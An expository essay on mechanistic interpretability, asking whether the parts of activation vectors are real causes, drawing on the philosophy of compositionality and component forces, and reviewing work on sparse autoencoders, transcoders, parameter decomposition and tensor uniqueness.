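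The contrast between the first two premises is problematic because it can depend on the choice of axes. If we had used (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles, "Jack loves Jill" would have been (1, 2, 3, 1), with Jack's vector in the first half and Jill's in the second. The parts would then have been present just as words are present in a sentence. But rotating and rescaling the space turns (1, 2, 3, 1) into (4, 3, −2, 1). If we adjusted the weights to match, the network would behave exactly as before, although the vector's parts would no longer be "present".

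Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, asks why it should matter whether the parts are explicitly present if that is only an implementation detail. Lormand insists that the parts must be in different places or times, because a state's location determines how soon it can affect other states. That might be a good reason to care about location in a brain, but it is a weaker one for a residual stream, where rotating the axes doesn't change what the network does.

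### Chords and tapes

Smolensky compared the parts of a vector to the notes of a chord. The sound waves combine into one complex wave, but each note still has its own effects, and we can hear it.

In defence of Fodor and McLaughlin, Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, replies that the individual waves in a chord really exist. Waves pass through each other unchanged, and a chord exists only because its component waves do. A vector is different, because a network can compute (4, 3, −2, 1) in one step. It is more like a recording of the chord on magnetic tape, which has a single magnetic pattern and not the patterns the notes would have made separately. Tetzlaff argues that patterns that would have existed in other circumstances can't have effects in the actual ones.

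An activation does seem more like the tape, since a network stores only the total. Tetzlaff adds that Smolensky would gain little if the parts were present the way waves are, because the network would then just be a classical machine built in an unusual way, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said.

Some defenders of neural networks suggest that a part can be a cause if it helped to produce the vector. Transformers often meet this condition, because each attention or MLP block computes its output before adding it to the residual stream. But as Tetzlaff points out, a vector has the same mathematical properties however it came about. If two histories produce the same total, a later layer that receives only that total will respond the same way to both.

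### Parts that a process can recover

The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to define compositionality without requiring the whole to physically contain its parts. His *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) defines a compositional scheme by what its representations are built from and what they break down into. A sentence meets this definition by concatenation, with its words as literal pieces of it. Other representations, such as tensor products, are only functionally compositional. General and reliable processes can build them from their parts and recover those parts, but the whole doesn't contain them.

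Lormand compares such representations to abbreviations. In the comparison, little people in the head write sentences on blackboards and save space by replacing each sentence with a single sign. To reason with the sign, they have to expand it back into the sentence, so they still need a language of thought. If they never expanded it, they would need a separate rule for every sentence, because a general rule has to match the parts of the sentences it applies to.

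*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) reports an experiment that tests this. Chalmers took 125 sentences like "John loves Michael" and their 125 passive versions, like "Michael is loved by John", with five possible words for each position. One network learned to compress each sentence into a list of 13 numbers and to decode the list back into the sentence. A second network then learned from 75 of the pairs to turn the list for an active sentence directly into the list for its passive version.

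The second network got all 50 remaining sentences right, and a network for the reverse direction did equally well. A network that had memorised each pair separately should have failed on new ones. So a network can apparently apply a general rule without first unpacking the sentence, which Lormand's comparison was supposed to rule out.

The test was easy in some ways, because the new sentences combined the same few words and the compressing network had already been trained on all 250 sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that this network generalised poorly when it was trained on only a sample of them, although a different way of coding the words solved this problem. The accuracy also doesn't show what happens inside the second network, whose middle layer could do some of the unpacking.

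However, our small example shows that unpacking isn't necessary. To turn "Jack loves Jill" into "Jill loves Jack", a network only has to reverse the signs of the last two numbers, which turns (4, 3, −2, 1) into (4, 3, 2, −1). This works for any two names, and the network never computes either name's vector.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that systematicity is a law of nature, whereas someone could just as easily wire such a network so that it can represent "Jack loves Jill" if and only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers answers that someone could wire a brain differently too. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces systematic networks, and the objection doesn't show that it can't.

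### What the explanation mentions

We naturally explain why reversing the signs works by mentioning Jack and Jill. Each half of the vector combines the two names, and the reversal swaps their roles. Tetzlaff discusses the philosopher Robert Matthews's argument that the parts are causes because they are essential to explaining what the network does. Tetzlaff replies that the explanation is mathematical and doesn't require the vectors for Jack and Jill to occur anywhere in the network.

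Another explanation doesn't mention Jack or Jill separately. The first half of the vector is the sum of the two names, (4, 3), and the second half is their difference, (−2, 1). The network keeps the sum and reverses the difference. Both explanations are correct, so even if anything mentioned in a good explanation were a cause, we would have two lists of parts to choose from.

Tetzlaff also discusses a more modest proposal from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. They suggest that the fact that the whole vector has Jack as its subject may be a cause, even if the vector for Jack isn't. Tetzlaff objects that this isn't a physical fact about the vector, because it depends on how the vector translates into a classical symbol. Two vectors that share a part needn't have any particular physical property in common.

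But in our example they do. Whenever Jack is the subject, the first and third numbers average 1 and the second and fourth average 2, whoever the object is. A later unit could easily respond to these averages. So something is present that can have effects, even if it isn't a separate vector for Jack.

### Component forces

Philosophers of physics have a similar dispute about forces. When two charged particles accelerate away from each other, gravity pulls them together while the electric force pushes them apart. To calculate the acceleration, physicists add the two component forces to get a total, the resultant. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1980 that only the resultant exists. *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* (Wilson, 2009) quotes her: "Nature does not 'add' forces."

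John Stuart Mill held that a body pulled north and east moves the full distance in both directions. Cartwright replied that a body pulled equally to the left and to the right doesn't move at all, though on Mill's view it would have moved several feet each way. Wilson points out that this shows only that the two motions aren't parts of the actual motion. The two forces could still be parts of the total force.

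Lewis Creary took the opposite view in 1981, arguing that the component forces were real and the resultant was a mathematical fiction. On his account, one set of laws gives the force that each source produces, and another law gives a body's acceleration when several forces act on it. An advantage of this view is that the law of gravitation is literally true even when an electric force also acts.

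Wilson reaches Cartwright's conclusion by a different argument. The resultant is enough to cause the acceleration, and so are the component forces together. If the resultant and the components are distinct and all exist, every such acceleration has two complete causes. Wilson prefers to deny that the components exist, partly because Newton's second law contains only one force and partly because we often feel only one. Someone on a spinning fairground ride, for example, feels a single force against the wall, not separate gravitational and centrifugal forces.

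Others accept both component and resultant forces. Massin's *The Composition of Forces* identifies the resultant with the component forces that don't counteract each other, so no force is counted twice. *A Non-reductive Model of Component Forces and Resultant Force* treats the resultant as a mixture of overlapping components.

The worry about counting causes twice also applies to activations. If red, square and the whole vector (1, 1) were three distinct causes of what a network does next, there would be one cause too many. We can answer, in the spirit of Massin, that the whole vector is red and square together, not a third cause.

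The case for real components is weaker for activations, though. Massin notes that gravity and air resistance on a falling apple have different sources, obey different laws, and act in different places, since gravity affects the whole apple and air resistance only its skin. These are reasons to believe in gravity and air resistance, but not in the other pairs of vectors with the same sum. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the output of one attention or MLP block, which also has a definite source. But several blocks might contribute to a vector for "formality", and one block's output might contribute to many concepts. So even if we accept Creary's view of forces, it doesn't follow that concept vectors are real components.

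Forces that cancel out can also have effects. A ball squeezed equally from both sides doesn't accelerate, but it is under stress, which Massin counts as an effect of forces. But if one block adds (2, 0) to the residual stream and the next adds (−2, 0), the total returns to what it was before. Any later component that reads only this total gives the same output as if neither block had added anything.

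### Changing one part at a time

We may be able to decide whether a part of a vector is a cause without settling whether it is a separate thing. Under interventionist theories of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, one variable causes another if changing the first, while holding the other relevant variables fixed, would change the second. By this standard, a part of a vector is a cause if changing it alone systematically changes the outcome.

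Lormand describes a drinks machine, adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies, that shows how this could work. The machine takes four kinds of coin:

| Coin | Drink |
|---|---|
| Round and red | Coffee with milk |
| Round and blue | Coffee without milk |
| Square and red | Tea with milk |
| Square and blue | Tea without milk |

If you change a coin's colour and keep its shape, you change only whether the drink has milk, so the colour is a cause. Lormand doesn't count colour and shape as parts in the sense that a language of thought requires, because a coin's redness is in the same place as its roundness, but they can have effects without being parts in that sense.

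This suggests an answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, who are right that something absent can't cause anything. When the activation is (1, 1), the amount of red in it is present as a property of the whole, though the vector for red needn't be present as a separate object. Changing that amount can change what the network does.

However, an activation also has an amount along every other direction. Suppose a later unit adds up the two coordinates of our colour and shape example, so that its output for the red square is 1 + 1 = 2. If we change red to blue and keep the shape, the activation becomes (−1, 1) and the output drops to 0. So colour is a cause of the output, and by the same reasoning, so is shape. But we could also use the rotated axes, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Moving the activation along (1, 1) changes the output, while moving it along (1, −1) doesn't. The same vector therefore has two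 parts that are causes if we use the original axes, but only one if we use the rotated axes.

This holds for any linear reader. If its weights are $g$, moving the activation a distance $t$ along a direction $e$ of length 1 changes its output by

$$t\,(g \cdot e).$$

Every direction that isn't perpendicular to $g$ therefore passes the test, and the effect is systematic because it is proportional to the size of the change.

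We can't change one part alone until we have decided what the other parts are. Suppose we describe the activation by its colour *x* and the total *s* = *x* + *y*, instead of by colour and shape. These two numbers also determine the activation. If we change *x* from 1 to −1 and hold *s* at 2, the activation becomes (−1, 3) and the output is still 2. So colour affects the output if we hold shape fixed, but not if we hold the total fixed.

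Considering only activations that the network actually produces would exclude the intervention that gives (−1, 3), but it wouldn't settle the choice of axes. Among the objects that do occur, replacing the red square with the blue square changes only the colour, and replacing it with the blue circle, which also has a coordinate of 0 along (1, −1), changes only the coordinate along (1, 1).

We could also require each part to control just one outcome, but which parts pass this test depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list the drinks machine's outcomes as drink and milk, the test seems to favour colour and shape, because swapping a round red coin for a square blue one changes both outcomes. But we could instead list whether the drink is coffee or tea, and whether it is one of the two "matching" drinks (coffee with milk and tea without). Then the same swap changes only one outcome, while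 changing the shape alone changes two. This is the same trick as with "Minnesotan" weather.

Davies's own argument is about the mechanisms inside the machine. If a machine that handles some of these coins also handles the others, and this is no accident, it must have a shared mechanism that delivers milk for both red coins. If that mechanism jams, neither red coin will produce milk. A machine with a separate mechanism for each coin could deliver the same drinks, but a jam in one mechanism would affect only one coin. So we can choose between the lists of parts by finding out which parts the mechanisms respond to.

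A mechanism that favours one set of parts of an activation over another would have to respond to them nonlinearly. The weights that read the activation are the obvious place to look for such a mechanism, but if they read it linearly, any change of basis can be offset by a change in the weights, leaving the output the same.

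## Features of the data and features the network uses

An SAE trained on a network's activations might have an atom for "red square" because the network uses that combination, or only because red squares are common in the data. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods like SAEs can't distinguish these cases, because they analyse only the activations and not what the network does with them. They proposed looking for the parts the network's own computation uses.

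The post distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are the ones that let us record a layer's activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones that give the simplest graph of the whole network's computation, where each node is a feature and each edge shows that one feature helps to compute another. A simple graph has few edges and has separate modules for separate tasks.

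In the network with one neuron for colour and another for shape, if colour and shape are the nodes, the graph has two edges, because each neuron depends on only one of them. If the nodes are the rotated axes, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the graph has four edges, because each neuron depends on both. Colour and shape are therefore the better candidates for features of the model, even though the rotated axes describe each of the four objects with a single number.

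When a linear map connects two layers, the definition is informative only if something else, such as the neurons, fixes the nodes in one of them. Otherwise, we can always choose the map's singular vectors as the nodes, and each node will then have at most one edge, whatever the map computes.

### How the two can differ

Structure in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses it. For example, a network might add two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *y* always equals the sine of *x* in its data, so every input lies on a wavy curve. The curve is the most striking thing about the activations, but the network doesn't use it and would add two numbers off the curve just as well. Apollo's version of this example allows any function and any complicated curve. Real text is also full of regularities, and a network of limited size can't use them all, but even the unused ones can leave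 traces in its activations. In the addition example, a simple way to check whether the network uses the curve is to test it on inputs off the curve.

Apollo's next example is a curve in a ten-dimensional space that the network does use. An SAE with 500 atoms could approximate the curve closely, with each atom covering a short stretch. The network might divide it into 100 pieces, mostly coarser than the SAE's but much finer where small differences matter for its task. Both dictionaries are sparse, but most of their atoms won't match, and we can't tell where the pieces need to be fine without looking at later layers. SAEs do cut up curves like this, including the curve in GPT-2 Small that encodes each token's position in the text. But the network's 100 pieces are hypothetical, so the example only shows that the two dictionaries could differ.

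The four coloured shapes make a stronger case, because the SAE picks out whole objects whether or not later layers read colour and shape separately. Apollo's researchers doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help. We could design an SAE to look for two separate attributes, but we would first have to know that the network uses them. A reader of the post objected that one could notice the two attributes without looking at later layers. ICA does find them, but the network may not use them. A network with a single neuron for the red square can have exactly the same activations as one that reads colour and shape separately, so any method that looks only at activations must give the same answer for both.

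Apollo's last example is a layer that approximates *x*². It has ten neurons, which each compute max(0, *ax* + *b*) for some *a* and *b*, and the next layer adds them up with fixed weights. We can make a cruder version with four neurons:

$$x^2 \approx \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) + 2\max(0,x-1) + 2\max(0,-x-1).$$

This is exact for whole numbers from −2 to 2. When *x* is 2, the activation is (2, 0, 1, 0), and when *x* is −2, it is (0, 2, 0, 1). An SAE would probably have separate atoms for these, which we could label "positive" and "negative". The labels would be correct, but the output is 4 in both cases, because the next layer only reads along (1, 1, 2, 2). Similarly, only one of the ten directions matters in Apollo's version. So an atom can have an accurate label even if the network doesn't use the distinction.

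In such a small network, we could find the important direction by looking at the output weights. This would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each, because the functions would have to share neurons. An SAE might then return many atoms that look meaningful but are by-products of computing something else.

### Interpretable atoms in random networks

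A network with random weights hasn't learned to use any concept, but atoms from Gerasimov and colleagues' random copy of GPT-2 could still get good explanation scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

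- the trained network
- the network before any training
- the trained network with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings
- a control, which is the trained network with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

They sampled 100 atoms from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a label for each atom. The same model then used the label to judge whether marked tokens had activated the atom. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

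In the largest model, the scores for the trained network overlapped with those for the random ones, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest model. In one fully randomised network, an atom responded to "vegetables", and its label scored 0.960. Another responded to the letters "cou" in words like "couple", but its label, "polite expressions of gratitude", still scored 0.946.

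One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any given word is absent from most sentences. If the inputs have the form $Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries, a random matrix $W$ turns them into $(WD)z$, with the same $z$. An SAE can then recover those non-zero entries from the random network's activations. Real networks have nonlinear parts, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random nonlinear layers seemed to preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

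So a high score doesn't show that an atom is a feature of the model. The SAEs did find something in the trained networks that came from training, but the average score didn't reflect it. In the random networks, atoms at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Atoms in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these atoms also had accurate labels.

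### Dictionaries that imitate the network

One way to take the network's computation into account is to train a dictionary to imitate it. A transcoder receives an MLP block's input $x$ and has to predict the block's output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A transcoder works like a TopK SAE, except that each atom detects a direction in a block's input and adds another direction to the block's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how GPT-2 Small handles "greater than". *Circuit Tracing* applied a cross-layer transcoder, whose atoms can write to several later layers, to an 18-layer language model. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers switch from SAEs trained on MLP outputs to a kind of transcoder. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*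 (2025) is closer to Apollo's idea of a simple graph. It trains one SAE on the block's input and another on its output, and encourages each output atom to depend on only a few input atoms.

To test whether transcoders find the right parts, we need a network whose parts we know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one by training a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one block, giving both the right number of atoms and the right sparsity. For each neuron's output vector, they then found the closest atom. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE did worse even though the data were sums of a few vectors, as sparse coding assumes. However, a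 cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder didn't fully recover the parts either.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. It did this fairly accurately, but each of its neurons drew mostly on about 150 of the original neurons. So two blocks can compute nearly the same function using different parts.

A transcoder could differ from the original block in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoder replaced these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right behaviour but hid the intermediate steps.

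In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many atoms were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of the atoms active at any time. The other atoms varied more between training runs.

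They also compared Jacobians, which describe how a small change in a block's input changes its output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's was about 0.3. The copies of neurons alone had the same similarity, while the remaining atoms had only about 0.05. This suggests that the copies account for most of the transcoder's match to the block's computation, at least for small changes in the input.

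But a single neuron can still respond to several concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. Some transcoder atoms combine two to four neurons and respond more specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model itself represents features like these. So atoms can be easier to label than neurons, even though neurons have the clearest role in the computation and the atoms may have no separate role in it.

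Another approach is to train a dictionary end to end, so that it preserves the network's final predictions rather than a layer's activations. An end-to-end SAE would have no reason to distinguish positive from negative *x* in the *x*² example. But dictionaries trained together this way can learn to compensate for each other's errors, so preserving the output doesn't guarantee that each one describes its own layer correctly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained end-to-end transcoders for all four MLP blocks of a small language model. The model's loss rose by as little as 0.32 when each transcoder received activations that included the earlier ones' errors, as in training, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when each received the original network's activations, which should have been easier.

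### Splitting up the weights

Instead of training a replacement, we can try to split up the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes to find the network's mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist", by looking for components that meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any given input.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

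*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims with a different training method. Bushnaq and colleagues developed this method further and applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where component *c* reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. A second network estimates which components the model needs for each token. It should then be possible to remove the others in any combination, including combinations that an adversary has chosen to do the most damage. They ended up with about 10,000 active components, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token.

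The adversary makes it harder to split a component into narrow copies. If each kind of input had its own copy, and only one counted as necessary at a time, the adversary could leave the other copies switched on, and their combined contribution would distort the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method eight times as many components, the number of active components hardly changed, whereas with transcoders the number of active atoms grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

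However, this doesn't rule out composites. In the network with one neuron for colour and one for shape, we can split the weights in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here is how many components each object needs:

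| Object | Neuron outputs | Colour and shape components | Components along (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is four for colour and shape but three for the rotated axes, so the preference for few components favours the composites, even though this network has separate neurons for colour and shape. This advantage disappears if colour and shape vary independently in strength. The component along (1, −1) is responsible for the red circle when its reading is positive and for the blue square when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of similar behaviour in some of their decompositions, where a component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its reading.

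The method also finds different components when run with different seeds. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for the directions that components read and write, but only 0.28 for whole components. Ordinary transcoders did better, at 0.61 to 0.81, while end-to-end transcoders reached 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms.

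Another possibility is that one correct set exists, but the method isn't yet good enough to find it. The adversary searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal would harm the model's output. After 20 search steps, it could change the output only moderately, but after 320 it could change it drastically, so some of those components were necessary. Until decompositions withstand such searches better, disagreement between runs is weak evidence that no unique answer exists.

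### Whether we need the network's own parts

None of Apollo's examples proves that activation-based methods must fail. When a reader pointed out that the post contained no conclusive argument, the reply was that this is why its title doesn't say "is doomed".

Other readers objected that we may not need to find the network's own parts. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", we can combine their effects on later layers to work out the effect of "red". Describing a computation at several levels can also be useful. On this view, the network has neither our concept "red" nor our concept "red square", and interpretability means translating whatever it does have into terms we understand.

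Apollo's side replied that the same defence would work for the raw coordinates of an activation, which contain all the information without an SAE's reconstruction errors. We could recover any feature from them by studying later layers, but a decomposition is supposed to do that for us. This objection seems right if we want to know which distinctions the network uses. If we only want to know what information an activation contains, an atom for "red square" is still far more helpful than a coordinate that nobody can label.

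The network's own parts wouldn't be labeled either. We could know all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are. So a perfect decomposition of the weights would show us the network's representations, but we would still need the data to find out what they represent.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations, so they might not add up to those activations. For example, suppose that three neurons read from the colour and shape plane, one detecting red, one detecting squares, and one detecting red squares. When the network sees a red square, all three output 1. The directions they read sum to (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), which is twice the actual activation of (1, 1). This network uses (1, 1) both as a single feature and as two separate features.

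## How a network could respond differently to one concept and to a sum

A network can't respond in two different ways to the same vector. The vector (1, 1) leads to the same output whether we call it "red square" or "red plus square". So whether the network treats a vector as one concept or several depends on how its response to the whole vector compares with its responses to the parts.

Suppose we split a vector into $a + b$. A downstream component treats the vector as a sum of these parts if its response to $a + b$ equals its response to $a$ plus its response to $b$. Otherwise, it treats the vector as a unit, at least relative to that split.

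### Linear readers

A linear reader multiplies the activation by a weight matrix $W$, so

$$W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$$

for every $a$ and $b$. Take the reader that adds the two coordinates of our colour and shape example, which gives 2 for the red square. If we split the red square into red and square, the responses are 1 and 1. If we split it into (3, 0) and (−2, 1), they are 3 and −1. A linear reader treats a vector as a sum of whatever parts we choose, so it gives us no reason to prefer colour and shape.

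We can split a weight matrix $W$ into parts in many different ways, just as we can split an activation. If $W = UV^{\top}$, then $W = (UM)(M^{-1}V^{\top})$ for any invertible matrix $M$.

### Two networks with the same activations

A network that reads a vector nonlinearly can respond differently to one concept and to a sum. Of the two networks that read from the colour and shape plane, one has separate gates for colour and shape, max(0, *x*) and max(0, *y*), and the other has a single joint gate, max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses the joint gate's formula to compute "and" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1.

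Let $F$ be a network's response, $h$ the activation we start from, and $a$ and $b$ two vectors we add to it. The interaction term is

$$I = F(h+a+b) - F(h+a) - F(h+b) + F(h).$$

It measures how much the effect of adding both vectors differs from the total of their separate effects. Here it is for red, $a = (1, 0)$, and square, $b = (0, 1)$, with the origin as $h$:

| Activation | Separate gates | Joint gate |
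|---|---|---|
| $h+a+b$ = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $h+a$ = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $h+b$ = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $h$ = (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Interaction term | (0, 0) | 1 |

The vector (1, 1) is therefore a sum for the first network and a unit for the second, even though the two networks can have identical activations. None of the four objects is at the origin, but we get the same result if we start from the blue circle at (−1, −1) and add (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every point we reach this way is one of the four objects.

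The separate gates also favour one way of splitting a vector over another. This network treats a red square as red plus square, but it doesn't treat plain red as a mixture of red squares and red circles. Plain red, (1, 0), equals half a red square plus half a red circle. The separate gates give (½, ½) for the first half and (½, 0) for the second, which add up to (1, ½). But they give (1, 0) for plain red, so the interaction term is (0, −½).

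The interaction term depends on the starting point. If we start from the red square and add red and square again, the joint gate outputs 3 when both are added, 2 when either is added alone and 1 when neither is added, so the term is zero. This kind of neuron is linear on either side of its threshold, so the term can be non-zero only if the steps cross the threshold.

A threshold can also produce an interaction between a vector and itself. The joint gate gives 0 for half a red square and 1 for a whole one, so adding the half to itself gives an interaction term of 1. A nonzero interaction term therefore doesn't show that the added vectors stand for different concepts. To find out which directions matter in a network, we have to compare its responses along many of them.

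The answer also depends on which reader we look at. Suppose a later neuron takes the outputs *u* and *v* of the separate gates and computes max(0, *u* + *v* − 1). Its interaction term for red and square is 1, so the first layer of readers responds to the red square as a sum, while the next responds to it as a unit.

### Squares and cubes

If $F$ is smooth and the steps are small, the interaction term is approximately $a^{\top}Hb$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $h$. Unfortunately, a single matrix still doesn't fix the directions. Suppose the network has one neuron that squares the colour coordinate and another that squares the shape coordinate, and it adds the results. Then its output is

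$$x^2 + y^2 = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 + \tfrac12(x-y)^2,$$

so a network that squares the rotated coordinates would do just as well. With cubes, this no longer works:

$$(x+y)^3 + (x-y)^3 = 2x^3 + 6xy^2,$$

which is not a multiple of $x^3 + y^3$. In fact, there is only one way to write $x^3 + y^3$ as a sum of two cubes of this kind, apart from the order.

The same idea applies to larger networks. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review results on networks of the form $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where each neuron *i* reads the input along $w_i$ and $\sigma$ is smooth. The third derivatives of $f$ form a tensor, which here means a three-dimensional array of numbers:

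$$\nabla^3 f(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i(x)\; w_i \otimes w_i \otimes w_i,$$

where $\gamma_i(x)$ is a number that depends on the input. There is one term for each neuron. If this is the only way to write the tensor with so few terms, we can recover the directions that the neurons read from the network's behaviour alone.

To see why tensors can have unique decompositions when matrices don't, think of a tensor as a stack of matrices that all have to use the same pieces. The tensor for $x^3 + y^3$ is, up to scale, a stack of two:

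$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pieces for the rotated axes are $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Any weighted sum of them has equal diagonal entries, so they can rebuild the sum of the two matrices in the stack, but neither matrix by itself.

Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for uniqueness in 1977, which *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) proves in a simpler way. Suppose a tensor is a sum of *R* terms,

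$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \otimes b_r \otimes c_r.$$

The Kruskal rank $k_A$ is the largest number *k* such that every set of *k* of the vectors $a_r$ is linearly independent, and $k_B$ and $k_C$ are the same for the other two sets. The decomposition is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scale of the vectors, if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2.$$

For colour and shape, *R* is 2 and each Kruskal rank is 2, so both sides equal 6 and the condition just holds. The condition isn't necessary for uniqueness, but *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) cites examples where the left side is one too small and uniqueness fails.

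The vectors don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that Kruskal's condition allows up to 1.5*d* − 1 terms in *d* dimensions, which is 1,151 for activations with 768 dimensions. According to Borsoi and colleagues, newer theorems show that almost all tensors of a given size and rank have a unique decomposition up to roughly *d*²/3 terms, which would be nearly 200,000 for the same activations.

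"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if we choose the vectors at random, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Consider the network that has one neuron for red, one for squares and one for red squares. Kruskal's condition fails here, because 6 is less than 8. If the three neurons contribute equally to the third derivative at some input, the tensor corresponds to

$$x^3 + y^3 + (x+y)^3 \approx (1.24x + 0.47y)^3 + (0.47x + 1.24y)^3.$$

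The smallest decomposition has only two terms, and neither matches any of the three neurons.

Using several inputs can help. *Decoupling multivariate functions using second-order information and tensors* (2018) gives an example with 200 inputs in which the matrix of first derivatives has no unique factorisation, but the tensor formed by stacking the Hessians at those inputs has one. Here, that means comparing interaction terms at different starting points. This works for $x^3 + y^3$, whose Hessian has diagonal entries $6x$ and $6y$, which change with the input, but not for $x^2 + y^2$, whose Hessian is the same everywhere.

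These results are hard to apply to a language model because most of them cover networks with a single hidden layer. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) warns that in deeper networks the derivatives lose their symmetric form, so identifying the weights this way may become unstable and is computationally intractable in general.

### Activation plateaus

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to favour some directions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a layer that computes "and" for every pair in a large set of features. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair, but a linear readout can recover each pair's "and" by averaging over many neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number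 of neurons required grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of features, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

Every reading contains small errors, which can build up over many layers. A network that computes this way has to suppress small amounts of activity along many directions while still responding to real features. This is called error correction, and it requires nonlinear readers.

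In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random activations had no such plateau. Rotating a real activation towards another real activation also changed the predictions sooner than rotating it in a random direction.

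Heimersheim later became less confident in the result about directions, because much of the difference may disappear with more realistic random directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) does report that GPT-2's output is especially sensitive to very small steps towards other real activations. But the difference between two real activations probably contains hundreds of features, so these experiments compare one kind of mixture with random directions and provide little evidence about pure vectors.

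Another objection, from a commenter, is that any model that works well should have plateaus, because many slightly different activations should lead to the same prediction whether or not the model uses superposition. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) fits this more general explanation. It found that plateaus are absent in networks with random weights, develop during training and have sharper edges in larger models. Dissimilar prompts tended to be in different regions. Moving from one prompt to another usually crossed a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of gates switched on or off along the way. So crossing one neuron's threshold doesn't necessarily change the output noticeably.

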